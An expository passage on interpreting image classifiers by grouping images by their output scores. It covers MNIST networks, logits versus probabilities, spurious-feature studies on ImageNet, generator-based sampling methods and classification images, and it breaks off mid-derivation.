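# Inferring what an image classifier has learned from example images grouped by its output

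## What a classifier outputs and how images can be grouped by it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for every category on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these numbers through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training on labelled pictures adjusts the constants in these calculations, called weights, until the right category usually gets the highest number. Nobody writes down a rule such as "a zero is a closed loop", and whatever rule the network follows is spread over thousands or millions of weights.

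A researcher can recover part of the rule a classifier has learned by studying images instead of the classifier's weights. The researcher groups images that receive similar numbers, looks at the images in each group side by side, and tries to infer which visual property changes from one group to the next. In its simplest form, this method only requires the ability to run the classifier.

### From pixels to logits

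Much of the work on small classifiers uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the early 1990s. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how its makers prepared it. Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits. The makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed its centre of gravity at the middle of a 28 by 28 image. Every pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). There are 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A variant of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, misclassifies about 0.8% of the test digits.

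LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters across the image. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained such a network to tell zeros from ones. A simplified version of their network has two layers of filters, an averaging step and a final layer.

A filter is a 3 by 3 grid of weights. The network places the grid over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products and stores the sum. Then it moves the grid one pixel along and repeats. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right column. The sum is 0 over plain black or plain white, and 3 × 255 = 765 where black on the left meets white on the right, so this filter responds to one kind of vertical edge.

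The stored sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give its width as

$o = \lfloor (i + 2p - k)/s \rfloor + 1$

where $i$ is the width of the input, $k$ the width of the filter, $s$ the number of pixels it moves at each step and $p$ the width of any border of zeros around the image. With $i = 28$, $k = 3$, $s = 1$ and no border, the map is 26 pixels wide. The first layer has 32 filters and so produces 32 maps. The network adds a constant to each sum, typically replaces negative results with zero, and passes the maps on. Each filter in the second layer covers a 3 by 3 patch of all 32 maps at once, which takes 288 weights, and the layer's 128 filters produce 128 maps of 24 by 24.

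The next step is pooling, which summarises a window of a map by its average or largest value. This network averages each whole map, which leaves 128 numbers, while many networks pool in smaller steps (2 by 2 windows would cut a 26 by 26 map to 13 by 13). For each class, the final layer multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get the class's logit.

This design limits what the network can have learned. Two stacked 3 by 3 filters cover only a 5 by 5 patch of the original image, and the averaging discards where each patch was. The logit is therefore a weighted sum of how much of each small pattern the image contains. Such a network cannot directly check for a closed loop 20 pixels high, even if it sorts zeros from ones almost perfectly, so a person can rule out the guess "it looks for the loop" without seeing any examples.

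### Logits, probabilities and differences

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn logits into probabilities the network applies a formula called softmax, which raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For two classes with logits $z_0$ and $z_1$, the probability of class 0 is

$p_0 = e^{z_0} / (e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}) = 1 / (1 + e^{-(z_0 - z_1)})$

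Only the difference $z_0 - z_1$ survives on the right-hand side. Four invented images make the consequence plain.

| Image | Logit for "0" | Logit for "1" | Difference | Probability of "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| D | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0.998 |

The network assigns "0" a probability $e^2$, or about 7.4, times that of "1" for both A and B, although every logit of A is 4 higher than the matching logit of B. The probabilities therefore don't determine the logits. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) reverses softmax by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm, which recovers the logits only up to an added constant. This gives 1 and −1 for both A and B.

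With two classes, the logit difference is enough to describe the decision. If it is above zero, the network classifies the image as "0"; if it is below zero, as "1". The distance from zero measures how strongly the network favors that class. Many two-class networks compute just one logit, which plays the same role (in the network of Liu and colleagues, high values stand for "1"). With ten classes, a researcher has more options and can sort images by one class's logit, the difference between two logits, or a probability. Here, "score" means whichever of these quantities is used.

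The choice affects which images end up in each group. The probability of "0" is higher in C and D than in A by the same amount, but in C this is because the evidence for "0" went up and in D because the evidence for "1" went down. A group of images with a high probability of "0" can contain both kinds. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. They got better-looking images by working with logits, though they note that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Measurements on MNIST are consistent with this. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports an average highest logit of 16.5 for ordinary digits, against 3.4 to 10.8 for digits that three different attacks had altered to fool the network.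 The suggested explanation is that the attacks succeed mostly by lowering the logits of the other classes.

Probabilities also bunch up near 1. A logit difference of 6 gives a probability of 0.998 and a difference of 16 gives 0.9999999, so a group defined as "probability above 0.99" includes images that sorting by logit would place far apart.

Logits carry some information that doesn't affect the classifier's decision. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to rebuild a photograph from its logits alone. They then added the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a classifier trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, this shift mainly altered the contrast and sharpness of the rebuilt picture. Brightening the original photographs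 also shifted that classifier's logits. The effect was weaker in an ordinarily trained network. Someone who sorted photographs by a single logit could therefore find brighter images at one end and conclude that brightness favours the class, when it had raised or lowered every class's logit together. The difference between two logits cancels any shift they share, so it is the safer score for finding what separates one class from another.

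### The space of all possible images

A classifier accepts any image of the right size, whether or not it looks like anything. The set of all such images is the input space. Liu and colleagues built a small example by cropping MNIST zeros and ones, shrinking them to 5 by 5 pixels and making each pixel black or white. This allows 2^25 = 33,554,432 different images, few enough that they ran the network on every one.

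The count is infeasible at full size, because each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, which gives 256^784 possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. These include all 70,000 MNIST digits and every photograph ever taken, shrunk to 28 by 28 and converted to greyscale. Nearly all the rest look like static, but the network still assigns a logit to each of them, as it does to a neatly written zero.

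Whether those images matter depends on the question. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) weight every possible input equally because, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to favor one over another. They then define the output distribution as the number of inputs at each output value. Someone who wants to know how a classifier will handle mail has less reason to give static the same weight as handwriting.

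### Choosing, selecting and reading images

Every method of this kind involves choosing where the images come from, which to keep, and how to interpret the ones kept.

The easiest source of images is an existing dataset. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this gives results directly relevant to the task, but the sample may miss important regions of the input space and contain many near-duplicates. Researchers can also feed the classifier random noise, or sample the whole input space with a procedure designed to find rare scores. A generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, can supply new images. Another technique, feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score.

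Olah and colleagues place several of these sources on a scale from unrestricted optimisation to dataset images. Unrestricted optimisation separates the features that cause the score from those that only occur alongside them, but it tends to produce noisy patterns that never occur in use. Because dataset images are realistic, they also contain whatever happens to accompany the cause. Generators are close to the dataset end of the scale, and it may also be unclear which features came from the classifier and which from the generator.

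Work on MNIST digits shows how much the source of the images matters. One study looked for the ideal image of each digit in two ways: by taking the training image with the highest probability, and by averaging the quarter of images whose outputs were closest to the ideal. Both methods necessarily produce pictures that resemble digits, because they start from images of digits. *Inverting Neural Networks*, a later paper by Pattichis and colleagues, shares two authors with that study. It starts from the desired output and runs the network backwards, layer by layer, adding at each layer a random change that the layer does not respond to. The resulting images get a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. They bear some resemblance to digits when the network has one layer, but look like noise when it is deeper.

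The paper rightly treats this as a vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence of what the networks have learned, because the procedure itself adds much of the noise. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into 10 logits leaves at least 774 independent directions in which the pixels can change without changing any logit. Random values in those directions will make the image look random, whatever the other ten directions contain.

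Researchers commonly keep the images with the highest scores, but these can mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit inside a network whose nine top-scoring images are all human faces, though it also responds to a cat's face. Another unit responds to flowers, but none appear in its top nine images. An alternative is to group images into bands of scores, such as logits between 5 and 6, and compare the bands. Giving every image in a band the same chance of selection produces a representative sample of that band. Picking the clearest cases biases the sample toward what the researcher considers clear.

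Someone then has to work out what the images in each group have in common. Liu and colleagues did this by eye and left automatic methods for later work. In the related study of language models, Liu and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 1 how far they agreed with the model on each sampled text, then averaged the ratings within each band. This gives a number for each band but no description of what its texts share. Averaging the images in a group brings out faint patterns that no single image shows, as long as they appear in the same place in every image. A bright stroke that may fall in any column averages out to an even grey. A program can also describe each group in words, but its description is a guess that needs the same checking as a person's.

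### When a shared property is evidence

Suppose all the images in a high-scoring group have some property in common. When does that tell us what the network uses?

A property shared by the images in a group sometimes tells us only about their source. Almost every MNIST image has a dark margin because of how the dataset's makers centred the digits, so any group drawn from MNIST will have dark margins, whatever its score. Comparing groups prevents this mistake, since a property that is equally common at high and low scores cannot explain the difference between them. It is harder to catch the opposite mistake, which is to miss a property that does affect the classifier. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, a shift no one would notice by looking through the images. They also found that networks trained on properly centred digits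 do substantially worse on the standard test set.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which studies small networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants, sets a stricter condition. One may infer that a network detects a feature shared by a set of points only if it gives similar outputs for the whole set. The method therefore samples points evenly and keeps those whose output is close to a chosen target. Points whose output is split between the two upper quadrants all lie above the horizontal axis, which is the feature those quadrants share. They also lie close to the vertical axis, on either side. This interpretation is easy to trust because there are only two coordinates and the task is known, whereas a photograph has thousands of properties that could vary together.

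Images that score highly for a class can share a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Photographs of fireboats nearly always contain water, for example, so a collection of high-scoring fireboats would show water whether or not the network relied on it. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, had better grounds for thinking that a network relied on water. They ran a million photographs through a large classifier, grouped similar patterns of internal activity and made a picture of each group's average. They also estimated how much each group raised the fireboat logit, and the groups that contributed most showed windows, cranes and water. The estimate was an approximation for the layer they used.

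The researchers tested these interpretations by editing photographs. One group of images seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with the teeth and pink mouth of a shark, so they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The classifier's top answer became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, with a patch of random noise for comparison. The patches produced the predicted class about two-fifths of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Noodles, which the pictures had linked to "wok" rather than "frying pan", were less effective at changing the classifier's answer when pasted into a photograph of a frying pan.

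## Realistic images selected or generated by their score

A researcher can sort a dataset by running the classifier once on each image and ordering the images by their scores. The researcher then examines the part of the list that is relevant to their question.

### Where to look in the sorted list

Most people look at the top-scoring images, which show what the classifier responds to most strongly. A property that most of these images lack cannot be necessary for a high score. But top-scoring images are much less useful for separating properties that raise the score together. Suppose a hummingbird's body adds 6 to the "hummingbird" logit and a red bird feeder adds 3. The top images, with logits near 9, all show a bird at a feeder. Images of a bird alone have logits near 6, and images of a feeder alone have logits near 3. People have to look that far down the list to learn that the feeder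 raises the score by itself.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argued against showing only the extremes. They studied the filters of AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, using over 60,000 images with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. For each concept, such as "dog", they found the filter whose strongest responses (the top 0.5%) best matched the outlined area. They scored each match as the area shared by the response and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Many images scored zero, often because the filter's response never passed the threshold. They ranked the remaining images by score and picked an example from each tenth. The best single filter picked out dogs and aeroplanes intelligibly only in the upper tenths, while a weighted combination of filters did so for most examples, including some of the lowest.

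This experiment ranked images by how well the response matched the outline, not by score. It shows that the best examples can make a filter look better than it is, but it doesn't show what lower-scoring images contain. The remedy also applies to scores, and is to take examples at several quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and check whether the interpretation still holds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) repeat this advice in *Probing the Probes*. They also describe looking at the most strongly activating images as arguably the most common way to interpret a direction in a network's internal activity, so the advice has not changed usual practice much.

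Images near the decision boundary, where two classes have almost equal scores, can show which features decide between them. A handwritten 4 whose top is nearly closed might get equal probabilities for "4" and "9". That would suggest that the gap matters, which is hard to see from high-scoring 4s if they all have a wide gap. However, datasets contain few such images. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, searched the 10,000 MNIST test digits for images where their classifier gave each of two classes a probability between 40% and 60%. They found 12, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. In the test set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in the same format, they found 162, covering 12 pairs.

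Confident errors, images with a high score for a class they don't belong to, are the best place to look for incidental cues, because something other than the object raised the score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each of 148 objects, such as horses, from the internal activity of a larger network. For each object, they collected images that the simple classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a new classifier to tell these false positives from ordinary images without the object. Although the new classifiers were trained without any images of the object, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing. The false positives must therefore share cues that often accompany the object.

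Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Booth and colleagues found 84 MNIST test digits that their classifier had misclassified with at least 85% confidence. They relabelled these digits themselves and judged that 60 were mislabelled in the dataset. They also inspected 93 of the 802 confident errors in Fashion-MNIST and judged 42 of them mislabelled according to the main text, or 52 according to the appendix. Without this check, a researcher would have tried to explain many errors that the classifier hadn't made.

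### Incidental features in ImageNet classifiers

Two groups used sorted photographs to find out how often large classifiers rely on something other than the object. Both worked with ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training photographs for each of 1,000 classes. They call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, and the classifier uses it anyway.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, sorted images by the numbers from which the network computes the logit, rather than by the logit itself. This helps to separate cues that appear together in the top-scoring images. Their network, trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, produces 2,048 of these numbers, which they call neural features, just before the final layer. To find the features that matter for a class, they averaged each feature over the images that the network assigned to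 the class, then multiplied that average by the weight connecting the feature to the class's logit. They kept the five features with the largest products.

For each feature, five crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions that activated it, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. The heatmaps and altered images matter because five images often have several things in common. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image made it clear that the feature responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted.

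The study covered 232 classes and 1,160 features. The workers judged 160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The researchers had chosen the classes partly for unusually high or low accuracy, so these rates might not have held for ImageNet as a whole. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the procedure to the remaining 768 classes and brought the total to 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That is 12.6% of all features examined, close to the original 13.8%.

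Five images are a small basis for a label, so Singla and Feizi checked whether the labels also fit images further down the list. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and asked new workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers thought the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The later study extended the check to the top 260 images, where the labels held for 86.8% of spurious features and 96.5% of the others. Labels based on the top images thus become less reliable further down the list, especially for spurious features.

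The researchers also added mild noise to the regions containing a feature and measured how often an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, still gave the right answer. For "drake", a male duck, its accuracy was 95.4% on clean images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced it by at least 41.5%, while noise on parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6%. For 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, corrupting at least one such feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than corrupting some part of the object did. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging part of the object. The average results are more informative. In four ordinary classifiers, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on the objects did.

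Noise can show that a classifier is sensitive to the water around a duck, but not whether water without a duck is enough to produce the answer "drake". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for what they call harmful features, cues strong enough to produce a class label on their own.

Their method splits each class's logit into parts. The network multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by its weight for the class, which gives 2,048 contributions. The researchers applied principal component analysis to these contributions, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most, using only the training images of that class. The logit then becomes

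$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + c_k$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$, $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$, and $c_k$ is the same for every image. Sorting images by one $\alpha_l$ groups them by one source of variation within the class. For "hummingbird", one component picked out photographs with a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images.

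For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the researchers optimised a plain grey image to raise that component's value. They kept the ten components whose optimised images received the highest probability for the class. A researcher looked at these images alongside the five training images with the highest value on the component. A component counted as spurious only if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

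The researchers then looked for photographs that contained the cue without the object. They sorted the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by the component's value and examined the top 625 that the network had assigned to the class. They kept an image if the class object was absent and three other classifiers gave the same wrong answer. This left 77 to 179 photographs per class. All four classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

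This work also provides a test of whether classifiers rely on water to recognise fireboats. Jets of water appear in the training images for both "fireboat" and "fountain", but more often in the "fireboat" images. The classifiers labelled many fountains with jets as fireboats, which is much stronger evidence that they rely on water than a set of high-scoring fireboats could be.

Neuhaus and colleagues turned these photographs into a benchmark with 75 images for each of 100 features. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives a real photograph of the class a higher probability for that class than a photograph showing only the cue, so a perfect classifier scores 1. The network used to find the features scored 0.630, which means it rated the cue-only photograph higher in about 37 of every 100 comparisons. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same 1,000 classes did better, and the three that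 the researchers highlight scored 0.803 to 0.882. Classifiers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, scored about 0.89 to 0.92.

These figures are more useful for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often cues mislead them in everyday use, because the researchers included only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already got wrong. Another result supports their interpretation of the components more directly. When they removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits, the original network's result rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 0.6 percentage points. If the components had mostly measured the objects, removing these contributions should have reduced accuracy far more.

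### How the result depends on the dataset

The choice of what to sort by matters as much as where to look. Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the network that Singla and Feizi's group had used and found the bird feeder, which the earlier method had missed. Singla and Feizi had ranked features by their average contribution across a class, and the top five for "hummingbird" picked out very similar photographs. A cue present in 15% of the photographs has little effect on an average, but it shows up more clearly with a method designed to find differences between photographs of the same class.

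Even a good ranking can only return images in the dataset. In ImageNet's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only in the class "hummingbird", so sorting those photographs by the "hummingbird" logit could never place an empty feeder near the top. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the test photographs come from similar sources. The researchers could separate the feeder from the bird only by searching a different collection.

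That collection had gaps too. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so sorting it by the feeder component brought up many images of red flowers, which parts of the feeders imitate. Someone who had searched only OpenImages could reasonably have concluded that the component detected red flowers rather than bird feeders, as the ImageNet images suggested. The researchers filled the gap by searching Flickr for "hummingbird feeder", but they could do so only because they already suspected feeders. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which builds on the Salient ImageNet procedure to sort data by bias, also depends on which images are available to sort.

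### Generating images at a chosen confidence

When a dataset lacks the images a researcher needs, an image generator may be able to supply them. Booth and colleagues' method, Bayes-TrEx, searches a generator's output for images to which a classifier assigns a chosen set of probabilities.

The user first picks a target output, such as 0.5 for "1", 0.5 for "7" and 0 for every other digit. A generator $g$ then turns a code $z$ into an image $g(z)$. For MNIST, the code is a list of five numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Because some codes are more likely than others, the generator can represent which images are common in the data. The researchers used two kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images and rebuild them, and its images tend to be blurry. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from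 real ones, and its images are sharper. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real digits, where lower is better, the GAN scored 11.83 and the autoencoder 72.33.

It would be natural to ask for images that meet the target exactly. Almost no code does so, and a search that counts every near miss as a complete failure has nothing to guide it. The method therefore accepts near misses at a discount. It gives each code the weight

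$p(z) \times \exp\left(-\lVert f(g(z)) - p^* \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$

where $p(z)$ is how likely the code is under the generator, $f(g(z))$ is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the image, $p^*$ is the target, and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the researchers used 0.05. An image at a distance of 0.05 from the target keeps 61% of the weight it would have had for an exact match, one at 0.1 keeps 14%, and one at 0.2 keeps 0.03%. A smaller $\sigma$ gives closer matches but makes the search harder.

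In the last step, the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw codes in proportion to their weights. The simplest version starts at some code and proposes a small random change. If the new code has a higher weight, the sampler moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and stays where it is if the move is rejected. For example, if two equally common images are at distances of 0.05 and 0.1 from the target, the sampler always accepts a proposed move from the farther image to the nearer one, and accepts the reverse move about 22% of the time. After enough steps, it visits each region of codes in proportion to that region's total weight.

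For digits and clothing, the researchers used a faster version of the sampler that follows the slope of the weight instead of guessing at random. They stopped after 2,000 samples, which takes about 40 minutes for MNIST at 1.18 seconds per sample. They chose this number for practical reasons, as there is no general test for whether such a sampler has run long enough.

Comparing full lists of probabilities becomes unwieldy with many classes, so the method uses simpler criteria for common queries. For confident images, it requires one class to have a probability near 1. For images split between two classes, it requires their probabilities to be nearly equal and the smaller one to exceed every other class's probability by about 0.5.

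The target is a probability, and very confident images all have probabilities close to 1, so the method gives them almost full weight even when their logits differ greatly.

### What the generated digits and clothes showed

Most samples came close to their targets. The table gives the average probabilities that Booth and colleagues report, with standard deviations. The last row comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes.

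| Images requested | Target | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "4" | 1 | 0.998 ± 0.008 |
| Split between "1" and "7" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.49 ± 0.02 and 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| Between "8" and "9" | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.581 ± 0.038 and 0.374 ± 0.039 |
| "8", from a generator without 8s | 1 | 0.982 ± 0.024 |
| "Pullover", from a generator without pullovers | 1 | 0.886 ± 0.027 |
| "Two cylinders", in scenes without cylinders | 1 | 0.545 ± 0.230 |

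The two-cylinder result shows why it is worth checking the scores of generated images before interpreting them. The researchers count it as a success because their method produced some confident errors of this kind and the CLEVR test set contains none, but the average sample was far from the target.

The autoencoder produced ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothes, compared with 10 and 12 in the test sets. No image was evenly split between 0 and 7. The researchers also moved the target probability from "8" to "9" in steps of 0.1, which gave a series of groups ordered by output. The lower loop of the digit generally shrank to a single stroke. Between "T-shirt" and "trousers", most images had both short sleeves and two legs, and the legs were already visible when the probability of "trousers" was only 0.1. The researchers concluded that legs matter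 for "trousers" and that sleeves and a wide top matter for "T-shirt". These are good hypotheses, but other properties of the images changed along with these features, and the researchers did not test whether erasing the legs lowered the probability of "trousers".

To get confident errors, the researchers trained the GAN on every class except one and then looked for images that the classifier would confidently assign to the missing class. Every image that met this target was an error, so they didn't need to check labels. The classifier labelled thin 8s as "1" and certain styles of 6 and 9 as "4", mistakes that a person might make too. Among the clothes, most errors involved similar items, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also labelled chunky shoes as bags.

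To test unfamiliar classes, the researchers trained a classifier on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 and a generator on the other five. The classifier gave the samples for each of its classes an average probability of at least 0.976, although none of the samples belonged to any of those classes. The clothing classifier, trained on five of the ten kinds of clothing, labelled unfamiliar sneakers as sandals or ankle boots, as expected. It also confidently labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

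High-confidence samples can also reveal a difference that overall accuracy does not show. The researchers compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on MNIST. One had also used unlabelled MNIST digits to adapt to the new style, which raised its accuracy from 61% to 71%. The researchers generated digits that each classifier labelled with high confidence and checked ten per class by hand. The adapted classifier had labelled 72% of its samples correctly, compared with 80% for the other classifier. In one group of images that the adapted classifier confidently labelled "1", every digit was a 0.

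In the rendered scenes, the researchers could test an interpretation by changing the scene. One scene contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier gave a 97.1% probability that it contained one sphere. A heatmap highlighted a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed that cylinder, the probability fell to 0.1%.

### The inverse set of a neuron

*Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2020) specifies a range of scores instead of a single target. It defines a neuron's inverse set as all natural-looking images $x$ for which $z_1 \le f(x) \le z_2$, where $f(x)$ is the neuron's activity and the user chooses the limits $z_1$ and $z_2$. The neuron can be a unit inside the network or an output. For an output, $f(x)$ is the class's logit, so the inverse set corresponds to a bin of logits, restricted to natural-looking images.

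To get varied images, the method starts with ten random codes and adjusts them to make their images differ as much as possible, until all ten images score inside the range. It measures the difference between two images by comparing the activity they produce in an intermediate layer of a classifier, because distances between raw pixels are too sensitive to small changes. It then takes small steps that push new images away from each other and from the previous ones, with a penalty for leaving the range. About 85 such steps gave the remaining 490 of 500 images.

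The researchers applied this to six ranges of the value of the "volcano" logit in CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. Images in both the highest and the lowest range showed volcanoes, but those in the highest range had far more lava and smoke. Some high-scoring images showed lava flowing into water, with no volcano. The top-scoring images alone would have revealed the lava, but not that a volcano with little lava still gets a moderate score.

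A unit in an earlier layer, known to detect faces, gave a more surprising result. Most images that scored between 170 and 200 showed human faces, and dog faces with fur appeared at scores between 260 and 300. The researchers concluded that the unit responds more strongly to furry faces, which they would have missed if they had searched only one of these ranges.

An inverse-set sample shows what kinds of image can get a given score but not how common each kind is, because the method deliberately spreads its images out. Bayes-TrEx comes closer to showing how common they are, because it draws images in proportion to how often the generator would produce them. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán report that their images were more diverse than those of an earlier method, with an average distance of 5.58 against 4.82 for "volcano", but their method tries to increase this same distance, so the comparison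 favours it. The pictures are better evidence of diversity. For "toilet paper", the earlier method mostly produced single rolls, while theirs also produced wrapped packs of different sizes.

### What a generator cannot draw

Both methods give the classifier only images of the form $g(z)$. If a classifier responds strongly to a pattern that no code produces, neither method will reveal it, whatever the target, range or sampler.

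In the digit experiments with a missing class, for example, the GAN trained without 8s still produced images that the classifier rated as 8s with an average probability of 0.98. The classifier had learned from ordinary 8s, but the generator could not produce them. A researcher who didn't know about the omission would see a collection of other digits and might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned a very odd concept of an 8.

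Most omissions are less obvious. For example, a generator trained on MNIST's centred digits is unlikely to show what the classifier does with a digit in a corner. The inverse-set study examined CaffeNet using a generator trained to rebuild photographs from the activity of one of CaffeNet's own layers. Such a generator has difficulty controlling details that the layer discards. It is also meant to produce realistic pictures, so if some kind of static produced an equally high "volcano" logit, the samples would probably not show it.

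The type of generator can also change what a boundary looks like. Booth and colleagues found many ambiguous digits with an autoencoder, which produced blurry images, but few with a sharper GAN. Either the sampler worked poorly with the GAN, or the classifier rarely split its probability evenly between two digits when the image was sharp. To test this, they trained a classifier to make such even splits: between "0" and "1" for every 0, between "1" and "2" for every 1, and so on. With this classifier, the GAN produced ambiguous images for all ten pairs, so the researchers concluded that ordinary classifiers seldom split their probability evenly on sharp digits.

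The test is less conclusive than it seems, because every clean 0 now satisfied the query. That gave the sampler a very large set of images to find, whereas an ordinary classifier is undecided only in a thin region between classes. Still, someone who saw only the autoencoder's images could have concluded that blur makes the classifier uncertain, when part of the blur came from the autoencoder.

Empty results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The generator trained without trousers never produced an image that the classifier confidently labelled "trousers". Perhaps no other clothing gets that label, the generator cannot produce the items that would, or the sampler failed to find them. Booth and colleagues warn that finding no bad samples does not show that a classifier has no defects. Repeating the query with a generator trained on different pictures would at least test whether the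 generator caused the empty result.

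## Averages of noise images grouped by predicted class

Any pattern can occur in random noise, so it doesn't have the gaps of a dataset or a generator. But a person can't interpret a single noise image, so researchers run a classifier on many of them, group the images by the label it assigns, and average each group. Subtracting one group's average from another's gives a classification image, a faint picture of the pixels that pushed the classifier toward one label or the other.

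### Origins in hearing and vision research

Psychologists developed this method to study people. In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) traces it to hearing experiments he began in 1965. Listeners judged whether a burst of noise contained a faint tone, and he looked for properties of the noise that correlated with their answers.

He moved to vision in 1996, with himself as the observer. Each image showed two short horizontal lines side by side under random noise. The left line stayed in place, and the right line was either level with it or one pixel higher. On some trials the noise happened to resemble a raised line, which made the answer "raised" more likely. After 1,600 trials, he averaged the noise separately for each combination of image and answer. The classification image is

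$c = (\bar{n}^{12} + \bar{n}^{22}) - (\bar{n}^{11} + \bar{n}^{21})$

where $\bar{n}^{sr}$ is the average noise over the trials that showed image $s$ and got answer $r$. Only the noise enters these averages, so the lines themselves cannot appear in the result unless the observer's answers put them there. A network will also label pure noise with no image underneath, in which case the formula shrinks to the average noise labelled 2 minus the average noise labelled 1.

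The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would have used only the pixels around the right one. Ahumada's classification image had weight around both lines, which means he was comparing them, presumably because he was unsure of their exact position. His percentage of correct answers could not have shown this.

Murray's *Classification images* (2011) reviews the next fifteen years of work, in which researchers added statistical tests, versions for tasks with more than two possible answers, and ways to study observers who do more than add up pixels.

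### What the average recovers from a linear classifier

The method works best on a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and chooses class A if the sum $w \cdot x$ is positive and class B if it is negative. Suppose every pixel of the noise is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 (mid-grey) and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each noise image then splits into two parts:

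$x = z\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} + r$

Here $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector, $z$ measures how much of the pattern $w$ the image contains, and $r$ is everything at right angles to that pattern. The label depends only on the sign of $z$. For this kind of noise, $r$ is independent of $z$, so it averages to zero in both groups. The number $z$ itself follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the positive half of such a curve has an average of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The negative half has the opposite average, so

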